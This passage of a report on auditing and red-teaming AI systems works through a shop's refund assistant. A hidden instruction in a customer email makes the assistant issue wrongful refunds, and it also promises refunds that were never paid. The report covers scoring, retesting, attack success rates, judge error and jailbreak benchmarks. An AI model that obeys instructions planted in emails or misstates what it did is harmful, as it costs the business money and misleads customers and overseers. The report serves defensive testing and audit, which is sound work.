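Testers paid a fixed fee still have a reason to please the client, because they may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields usually set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this suits frontier AI, where there are few companies to audit. They also recommend that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any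 they hold. The shop's testers could address much of this by stating in two sentences what share of their income comes from the shop and whether they also sell it the repairs.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between developer and evaluator settle access, information handling, independence and legal protection. It warns that too much developer control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. The developer still needs a chance to correct factual errors in a draft. Brundage and colleagues propose recording its objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them.

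### The instructions testers received

Two teams with the same access and budget may look for different things if their instructions differ. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each category of harm in detail, while others left harm undefined.

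They then tested how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to personal autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated method refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. A judge model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

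The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. Changing the harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, those factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

The near-tie may not hold elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues compared only three kinds of harm, and their five targets came from just two model families, Mistral and GLM. A wider range of models could make the choice of target look much more important. They repeated the experiment on a proprietary frontier model and found the same patterns, but with lower success rates overall. All the testers were AI agents, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the same texts. Changing the harm named in an instruction also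 changes the task, so this part of the effect comes from scope more than wording.

Attack success rates also varied with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, and the originals also differed in other ways.

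Nobody should rank two assistants on a difference of three or four percentage points without knowing what each team was told to look for. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable", which is too strong for the shop's purposes, since a successful theft of 1,000 euros needs little interpretation. The instructions also limit what a reader can conclude. If the shop's testers were told to pursue refunds and reported no leaked customer addresses, that is not evidence that the addresses are safe.

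Ideally, a report includes the exact instructions the testers received. Where the wording could help an attacker, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along 13 dimensions from their review. These include the risk named, the length, any examples or definitions, the expertise required, forbidden actions, time limits and incentives. The shop's testers could write that they worked from one page, which named unauthorised refunds as the goal, contained no sample attacks, and defined success as a completed payment in test mode.

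### From test results to an audit conclusion

When an auditor uses these tests to judge a company's claims, the results go into the standard audit report that Brundage and colleagues propose. The scope section should list the risks the auditor assessed, what was excluded and why, and any limits on the work. The report should separately state the level of assurance, then give the auditor's conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations for fixing the problems. It should also document the evidence and analysis in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps, except where a technique is unique to the original auditor. Outsiders may get only a summary, but it should still include the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

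The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are separate from RUSI's access levels, which have a similar abbreviation.

| Assurance level | Duration | Main evidence | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
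| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper tests, internal records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware and logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit, because the auditor takes so much on trust. A reader who sees "audited" beside "AAL-1" should therefore take it to mean a short, independent check of one system. The scale was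 designed for companies that develop frontier models, so a test of a shop's refund assistant does not need an AAL level.

At any level, the conclusion should lapse when its stated conditions no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the changes that would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certification would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed it. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the company runs.

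There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be before it counts, so the auditor must set the rule in each case. For the refund assistant, changes to the model, tools, refund limit or written instructions should count, and so should a weaker mail filter. A correction to the shop's opening hours would not. Because the developer might alter the model without telling the shop, the auditor should also set an expiry date, perhaps three months away. Findings of successful attacks should not expire on that date. The shop should assume that an attack still works until someone has tried it again on the new system.

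## How should a single vulnerability be written up, rated and followed to its fix?

One of the emails that the shop's testers sent in June 2026 got the assistant to refund 180 euros that the shop did not owe. The email complained about a side table and contained a hidden instruction. When the testers sent it 200 times, the assistant issued the refund 14 times. The shop's engineers need to know what to repair, and an auditor reading the file months later needs to know whether they repaired it.

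OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, offers a machine-readable format for recording vulnerabilities in AI agents (AI systems that act through tools). The format holds the severity score and the numbers used to calculate it, but it has no fields for evidence, owner, status or retest. If a tester used only this format, the shop would have no evidence to check the score against and nobody assigned to fix the flaw. The record below adds the missing fields.

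| Field | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RA-03, prompt injection through a customer email |
| Affected component | The assistant (model release and instruction file as tested) and its payment tool |
| Preconditions | A customer account and a paid order of up to 200 euros that the shop has not refunded |
| What the attacker gains | 180 euros per successful email, while keeping the goods |
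| Evidence | Emails, replies, tool calls and payment records from every trial, in a restricted annex |
| Repeat rate | 14 wrongful refunds in 200 trials; none in 100 trials without the hidden instruction |
| Severity | 5.3 (Medium) on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws; 7.1 (High) on OWASP's scale for AI agents |
| Likely cause | The assistant obeys text inside an email, and the payment tool acts on the assistant's request alone |
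| Recommended fix | The payment tool pays only if the warehouse has recorded the item's return; an employee decides all other refunds |
| Owner | The shop's payments engineer, by name, with a deadline of 26 June 2026 |
| Status | Fixed, retest passed |
| Retest | 29 and 30 June 2026: no wrongful refunds in 200 trials |

The preconditions tell the shop who could carry out the attack. Here it is any customer with a suitable order.

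The testers ran 100 trials without the hidden instruction because the assistant might also misread an honest complaint. Without those trials, they couldn't tell whether some of the 14 refunds were ordinary mistakes. The write-up calls the cause "likely" because the testers worked from outside the system and inferred it from the difference between the two sets of trials. If an engineer with internal logs later finds a different cause, the record should keep both explanations, with dates.

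### Evidence that the refund took effect

Because the assistant can promise a refund without issuing it, the shop's testers counted three things in their 200 trials:

| What the testers observed | What it establishes | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| The reply promises a refund | The assistant wrote a promise | 31 |
| The assistant sends a refund request to the payment tool | It tried to act | 17 |
| The payment record changes to "refunded" | The action took effect | 14 |

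Three of the 17 requests failed because the assistant gave the wrong order number. Of the 14 completed refunds, 12 were promised in the assistant's reply and two weren't mentioned. A judge who read only the replies would have reported 31 successful attacks, more than twice the real number, and would still have missed the two unmentioned refunds.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. It has 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, including a banking assistant, an email agent and an online shop. It measures how well automated red-teaming services can cause real violations. A separate checker decides each outcome from records that the attacker cannot reach. The benchmark also stores the service's own verdict, so researchers can examine cases where the two disagree.

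In one scenario, which closely resembles the furniture shop's, the attacker tries to make a merchant's agent issue an unauthorised refund. The checker looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that authorises none. To identify these, it needs a snapshot of the records from before the agent acts. In the banking scenario, it takes the snapshot only after the attacker has planted the hostile material, so that records from the attacker's preparations don't count as the agent's actions.

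Zhou and colleagues recommend pairing this outcome check with an execution trace, a log of each message and tool call in order. In one of their two case studies, an office assistant refused an attacker's first request for details from a confidential memo but disclosed them by the fifth message. The trace showed that the assistant had got the details from a second agent without telling that agent who wanted them or that the person's right to see them was disputed. An engineer who saw only the leaked details would not know that the exchange between the two agents needed fixing.

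In the other case study, ten messages failed to extract a secret from a coding agent. Both runs used the same red-teaming service, so they illustrate the method well but provide little evidence of how reliably any service finds flaws.

Zhou and colleagues record execution errors separately, because an attack that times out or never arrives is not evidence that the agent resisted it. If the mail server had rejected 50 of the shop's 200 emails, the testers should have reported 14 refunds in 150 completed trials. They should also note in the evidence field that the refunds were made in test mode, because a bank's fraud check might have stopped some of them in live use.

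### Rating the finding with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns the system. Version 4.0 dates from November 2023, according to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The tester sets 11 base metrics, and a calculator turns them into a score.

| Base metric | Setting | Reason |
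|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attack arrives by email |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker can resend one prepared email unchanged |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual conditions in the shop's systems |
| Privileges required | Low | An ordinary customer account is enough |
| User interaction | None | No employee has to click or approve anything |
| Confidentiality of the vulnerable system | None | The attacker learns nothing secret |
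| Integrity of the vulnerable system | Low | Payment records change wrongly, up to 200 euros at a time |
| Availability of the vulnerable system | None | The assistant keeps working |
| The same three for subsequent systems | None | The harm stays within the assistant and its payment tool |

These settings give a score of 5.3, which counts as Medium. OWASP uses the same settings for a very different flaw, an AI system that keeps incomplete logs. The two flaws get the same score partly because each impact metric can only be High, Low or None (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*). CVSS has no field for the amount of money lost.

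Another tester could reasonably choose different settings. They might rate "attack complexity" as High, which would lower the score, because the email had to get past a mail filter and writing one that does takes some skill. A report should therefore print every setting beside the result.

CVSS also has no metric for success rate. A tester could set "attack requirements" to Present to signal that the attack doesn't always work. But that metric has only two values, so the score would fall by the same amount whether the attack worked 7% or 70% of the time.

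FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Two other groups of metrics, "threat" and "environmental", adapt the score to what attackers are doing and to the organisation's systems. If nobody sets them, the calculator uses worst-case values, so recording that the refund attack exists only as a demonstration would lower the shop's score. Rapid7 (2023) gives the label CVSS-BTE for scores that include both groups and CVSS-B for a base score alone. A reader who sees 5.3 without a label cannot tell whether it takes the shop's circumstances into account.

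### What the OWASP score adds

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds points for features that could make a flaw more damaging. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version to 19 March 2026. The tester scores ten features at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Pays refunds of up to 200 euros without approval |
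| Tools | 0.5 | Can pay, but only within a limit |
| Natural language | 1 | The text of an email leads directly to tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | Uses only the email and the order record |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Answers vary, but the refund limit bounds the result |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the tool calls but not the reasons for them |
| Memory, changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 each | The assistant has none of these |

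The total is 4. The system then calculates the uplift, the points it adds to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. For the refund assistant, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.8. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The testers chose 1 because the attack had got past the trained refusals and the mail filter, and because the 200-euro rule had already lowered the integrity rating. The final score is 7.1, which counts as High.

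The rating depends on small judgements. If the testers had scored autonomy at 0.5, because an employee approves the large refunds, the score would have been 6.9, which is Medium. If they had counted the existing defences as partial, it would have been 5.9. OWASP advises readers to use the severity band instead of the decimals, but here a half-point difference on one feature changes the band.

AIVSS accounts for autonomy, which CVSS does not. It deals less well with attacks that work only some of the time. OWASP acknowledges that a flaw in an agent may appear intermittently, yet the formula has no input for a measured success rate. Instead, unpredictability raises the score. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same email and paid out in all 200 trials, its unpredictability score would fall to 0 and the final score to 6.9. An attack that always works would then rate lower than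 one that works 7% of the time. Unpredictable systems are harder to defend, but that can't justify rating the more reliable attack lower.

Neither scale is good at rating harm other than a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a hidden instruction made the assistant insult customers, without leaking data, altering records or interrupting service. That flaw would score 0 on CVSS and 3.9, or Low, on AIVSS. The AIVSS score would come entirely from the assistant's features and would be the same however vile the insults were. CVSS can cover physical injury, since FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes human safety among the subsequent systems that an attack can affect, but it has no obvious place for humiliation or discrimination. In its own example of an attacker steering an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, OWASP scores the harm as small losses of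 confidentiality and integrity, which seems forced.

That example scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. All ten of OWASP's worked examples rate High or Critical on AIVSS, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. This is partly because the examples assume no effective defences. Still, a scale that rates nearly everything as urgent is little help to organisations deciding what to fix first. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method that would turn severity bands into decisions for each one, which may be more useful.

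For now, the severity field should give the scores with their inputs and describe the loss in plain terms, so that a manager can act on it without understanding either scoring system. The refund attack pays 180 euros per success and succeeded in 14 of 200 trials. At that rate, a thief would need to send about 86 emails on average to collect six refunds and pass the 1,000-euro goal in the threat model.

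### Four ways to respond

The shop could try to fix the model, add a filter, limit what the payment tool may do, or accept the risk. Each response leaves different weaknesses, so "remediated" is too vague for a report.

Fixing the model means making the assistant less likely to obey instructions inside an email. The shop can rewrite its own instructions to the assistant, but only the developer can retrain the model. A successful fix would protect every tool the assistant uses, though the improvement may be partial. Retraining can also change other behaviour, so the shop would have to repeat its other tests.

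A filter is quicker to install, and the shop controls it. It might block the testers' email every time and still let through a reworded version. It might also block emails from honest customers who write "please approve my refund", so the shop needs to measure both kinds of error.

Limiting the payment tool stops the assistant from paying out when an email fools it, though emails can still fool it. Under the recommended fix, the tool checks the warehouse's record of returned goods, which a customer cannot change by email. An engineer can read that rule and test it directly. The fix also slows service, because a customer whose table arrives scratched must now return it or wait for an employee.

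OWASP recommends constraining an agent instead of patching the underlying flaw when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. The refund finding doesn't meet that test, since its uplift is 1.8 and its CVSS score is 5.3. Constraining the agent is still the better fix, because a hidden instruction that cannot trigger a payment produces only a misleading reply.

Accepting the risk can be reasonable when the possible loss is small or the repair costs more than it saves. OWASP describes acceptance as keeping the remaining risk within a defined tolerance, and says someone at the right level of the organisation should explicitly approve high-risk systems. The record should name that person and give the reason, the largest acceptable loss and an end date. The vulnerability should be marked "accepted", not "closed", because the attack still works.

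### How often companies finish the repair

Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reports 2026 figures from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. About one in three of Cobalt's findings in AI systems had a high-risk rating, compared with nearly one in eight for other systems. Companies had resolved 38.4% of the serious AI findings. That share had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest for any type of system Cobalt tracks.

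Cobalt attributes the low share to three things: few staff understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new and have immature security processes, and repairs often depend on an outside model vendor. If the shop had chosen to fix the model, for example, its payments engineer could only have asked the developer for help and waited. In that case, the record's owner field should name a contact at the developer and someone at the shop who can restrict the payment tool in the meantime.

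These data come from one vendor, Cobalt, whose clients chose to pay for its tests and which has a commercial interest in showing that AI needs more testing. The high-risk share may mean that AI flaws are more dangerous, or that testers rate unfamiliar flaws more harshly. The worked scores above show how much a rating can depend on the tester's judgment.

The same report includes a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. More than half of the leaders said their company consistently met its repair deadlines, but only about one in seven practitioners agreed. An auditor should therefore ask for retest records before relying on a manager's summary.

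### What a retest must repeat

The retest should differ from the original test only in the fix. The shop's testers kept the same email, model version, instructions, filter settings and definition of success, and again completed 200 trials. Each trial had its own unrefunded order, as in the original test, because a second attempt on a refunded order would fail whether or not the fix worked. Zhou and colleagues restore their applications to a prepared starting state between runs for a similar reason.

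The testers should also switch the fix off in the test copy and confirm that the attack still works there. If the developer has changed the model since the first test, that change may have stopped the attack, and the testers would wrongly credit the payment rule. They can then record that the attack produced no refunds in 200 trials with the fix on, which doesn't prove that no email can produce one.

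The testers should at least repeat the old email. They should also spend part of the retest trying to get around the fix, for example by looking for other ways to make the warehouse record show a return, because a thief who learns about the new rule will change approach. Finally, they should send honest refund requests, since a payment tool that refuses everyone would also pass the attack test.

In the shop's retest, 27 of the 200 replies still promised the customer a refund, although the payment tool paid nothing. The testers closed RA-03, which concerned wrongful payments, and opened RA-04 for the false promises. The shop accepted that risk until the end of September and made its head of customer service the owner, because her team could correct the promises by email. If the shop later gives the assistant a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the testers should send the original email again,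 because the new rule covers only the payment tool.

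## What do robustness scores and attack success rates measure?

The hidden instruction in finding RA-03 produced a wrongful refund in 14 of 200 trials, so the attack success rate was 7% as a share of trials. As a share of goals, it was 100%, because the testers had one goal, a wrongful refund, and they reached it. Researchers publish both kinds of figure under the same name, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one it is.

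Robustness scores for classifiers are easier to pin down, because researchers can state exactly how much the attacker may change.

### Accuracy under attack

Suppose the furniture shop also runs a classifier that sorts customers' photographs into "damaged" and "undamaged". Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs that it sorts correctly. To measure robust accuracy, the testers first limit how much an attacker can alter each photograph. They might allow changes to each pixel's brightness of at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which most people would hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier sorts correctly under every alteration within that limit. Changing the limit changes the score, so the report has to state the limit next to the score.

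Testers cannot try every alteration, even for one small photograph, so they run a named attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful alteration, and count the photographs for which it finds none. This count can be too high, because a better attack might find a harmful alteration that this one missed, but never too low, because a photograph with a harmful alteration is certainly not robust. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) states that a failed attack at a given limit does not guarantee that the model is safe there.

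Certified methods approach the true figure from below. For a given photograph, they try to prove mathematically that no alteration within the limit changes the answer. A method may fail to find a proof for a photograph that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy can be too low but never too high. For any fixed set of photographs and any fixed limit:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a named attack ≤ clean accuracy

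(The last step holds because an attacker is free to leave a photograph alone.)

Suppose the classifier sorts 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly and still sorts 600 of those correctly under attack, and the testers can certify 400 as robust. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 60%. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof method would raise the lower bound. If the report prints only "60% robust accuracy", readers aren't told that this is an upper bound and that the true figure may be lower.

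If developers train a model against the same attack that testers later use, its measured robustness may rise while its true robustness barely improves. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), such training often makes a classifier robust to that attack but not to new ones.

Certification avoids this problem but is hard to compute. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) describes complete certification as NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Researchers therefore restrict it to small networks and datasets or accept probabilistic guarantees. The proof also covers only attackers who respect the limit, which excludes a customer who sends a photograph of somebody else's scratched table. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) (ℓp is a family of ways to measure the size of an alteration) defends certified accuracy as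 a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker who respects the limit, under a mild assumption about the data.

Emails have no equally natural limit on how much an attacker can change. A hostile email may differ from an honest one by a sentence or in every word. Testers of language models therefore usually count how often attacks succeed. The count covers only the attacks they tried, just as testing a classifier against a named attack covers only that attack.

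### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which they write as α. Four choices fix what α is:

- the goals, meaning which harmful results the attacker wants and how often each one comes up in the test
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources and the model's settings
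- the success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful
- the counting rule, which combines several tries at a goal into one verdict

If the testers change any of these, α changes, even if the system stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

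An attack success rate can be misleading if the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" requests about political activity from a large published comparison of jailbreak methods. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying with only one of the ten would clearly break the relevant OpenAI policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can help with campaign material. A model can answer yes without producing any, so a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of unsafe behaviour.

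Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. If the requests about fraud are crude and the requests about weapons are subtle, a higher success rate for weapons may only reflect the harder requests. Test designers rarely try to match difficulty across categories.

### How many tries a goal gets

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its new method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks words, and 0.31 for an established method, which adds computer-optimised text to each request. It concluded that the new method was more effective.

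The new method drew eight responses from each of 49 settings, making 392 tries per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. The rival method ran 500 rounds of optimisation but produced only one response for the judge. The new method's score of 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 tries works, while the rival's 0.31 estimates how often a single try works.

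The difference matters because small chances add up, as they did for the attacker with a budget of 400 emails. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so an attack that almost never works on a single try would get a near-perfect score under the first counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have let the rival use 392 of the 500 texts it had produced along the way.

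They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. For the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings. The rate for at least one success in 49 climbed steadily as the settings became more random. This looks odd until one considers the individual goals. Imagine two goals. Under the first setting, one works 40% of the time and the other never does. Under the second setting, both work 20% of the time. The average is 20% in each case, but over 49 tries the attacker reaches one goal of two under the first setting and almost certainly both under the second. More randomness had spread small chances of success across more goals. (In the 7B version of the model, the single-try rate rose more noticeably too.)

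Repeating a plain request can work about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with about 50 tries, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and highly random sampling also produces garbled text that a judge may misread, so the 83% could be inflated. Even so, a single plain request seems to be the wrong baseline for an attack that gets 50 tries.

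Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found something similar at the default setting of a popular tool for running models. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answer to any of 50 plain requests when asked once. When they asked each one 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half the requests. The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, another small model, also reversed when they limited the number of tries. A rewriting attack initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack. After they capped both at five responses per goal, the rates were 16% and 66%. The cap also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the response count.

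Most attacks also have settings, and researchers often publish the result for the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine settings of one attack against Mistral-7B on 100 requests. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on about 40%, while at least one of the nine succeeded on 88%. For a second attack with 36 settings, the figures were 81%, 16% and 100%. They want researchers to publish all three figures. That would help, but the last figure needs careful interpretation. A request that faces 36 settings also gets 36 tries, so the repetition effect probably explains part of the rise from 81% to 100%.

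Some attackers need an attack that works reliably. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, report that success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when the same jailbreak has to work on more than one attempt. The right counting rule depends on the attacker in the threat model:

| Counting rule | When a goal counts as reached | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | The only response succeeds | Someone with one chance |
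| Any of K tries | At least one of K responses succeeds | Someone who can keep trying at little cost |
| Best setting | The response succeeds under the one setting that works best overall | Someone who copies the best published version |
| Any setting | The response succeeds under at least one setting tested | Someone who works through every version |
| Repeated success | Several responses in a row succeed | Someone who needs a dependable tool |

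The second row applies to the shop's thief, who can send emails for free and loses nothing when one fails. Readers can't rely on the usual labels to find the right row. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "Top-1" means success in any of several tries in some papers and the success of the best single attack in others.

### When the judge is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the judge correctly identifies successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small models with three different judges. The first judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% with the first judge, 62.7% with the second and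 2.7% with the third. It ranked first of the eight attacks with two judges and last with the other.

They then read the Vicuna responses that the second judge's scoring model had selected. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains neither a refusal nor help, so a rule that counts it as a successful attack measures something other than harm. The 2.7% figure isn't necessarily correct either, because nobody had validated the third judge for this task.

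The effect of judge error on a rate is easy to derive. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In N responses there are αN real successes, of which the judge counts TPR × αN. There are (1 − α)N failures, of which the judge counts FPR × (1 − α)N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

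expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The error rates below follow from those figures and the two results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
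| Real successes counted, TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly counted, FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 60% |

A buyer would choose system A because of a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this, so a report needs to state both error rates separately for each system and each attack.

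The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The study also found that its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful.

The shop's records give a smaller example. The payment records show that 14 of 200 attempts succeeded, a true rate of 7%. A judge who reads only the assistant's replies catches 12 of the 14 successes (a TPR of 86%) and wrongly counts 19 of the 186 failures as successes (an FPR of 10%). Because most attempts fail, even this modest FPR produces more false successes than there are real ones, and the judge reports 31 successes, a rate of 15.5%.

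With measured error rates, a tester can run the formula backwards:

α = (expected rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, which is the correct rate. The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the testers measured those rates on another model's responses, the corrected figure may be less accurate than the raw one.

The formula covers one response per goal. With many tries, false positives accumulate as successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes, independently each time, would credit the attacker with about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if no attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) treats this as a form of "judge-hacking", because an attack method can raise its score just by generating many candidates. Testers who check their judge on single responses should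 check it again on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response.

### What 14 out of 200 means

The payment records decided each trial of the refund attack, so judge error is a minor concern there. Chance matters more. Another 200 trials of the same email would probably not produce exactly 14 refunds. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

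(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.07 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. One refund in 20 trials would have given a similar-looking rate of 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 24%.

A thief who sends the email ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, of getting at least one refund. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 7% gives a range of roughly 35% to 70%, so "about half" is as precise as the data allow. One refund is 180 euros, well short of the 1,000 euros in the threat model.

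The 52% holds if every try has the same 7% chance of success and the tries are independent, but either condition could fail. Each of the 200 trials used a different order, and perhaps the assistant always grants the refund when the order is for a side table and never otherwise. If side tables made up 7% of the orders, the testers would see the same 14 refunds, but a thief who kept writing about one wardrobe would never get a refund. The thief's chances would also fall if an employee noticed the third identical complaint, and might rise if the thief reworded the email after each failure. The testers could easily check part of this by sending the email several times about the same order.

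The interval also applies only to this email. The testers chose it because it had already worked once, so they were right to run 200 new trials and exclude the first success from the count. Other hostile emails may succeed more or less often, and nobody can calculate which from these 200 trials.

### A large benchmark with all these problems

The shop's testers compared their hostile emails with 100 similar ones that lacked the hidden instruction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, sends each harmful request to a model twice, once as it stands and once inside a jailbreak. The rise in unsafe responses under the jailbreak is the "resilience gap". Pairing the requests avoids the common error of crediting the jailbreak for requests that the model would have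 answered anyway.

The test covered eight open-weight systems and used 264 seed prompts (the original harmful requests), 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The reported results cover 11 jailbreak attacks, each a single text message. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private. The team chose the strongest settings for each attack using separate development prompts, which keeps the attacks from being fitted to the test. For most kinds of harm, a response counted as unsafe if it endorsed the harmful act, treated the request as routine, or gave practical help with it.

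Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points across the eight systems. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the mean for the five larger ones must be close to zero. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses with a jailbreak than without one.

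A negative gap might mean that the model detects the form of a jailbreak and refuses it regardless of content. It might also mean that the model failed to interpret the disguised request, or that the judge failed to interpret the disguised answer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Only the first would be good news for a customer, and even then the model might also refuse harmless messages that look like jailbreaks.

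The kinds of harm differ just as much:

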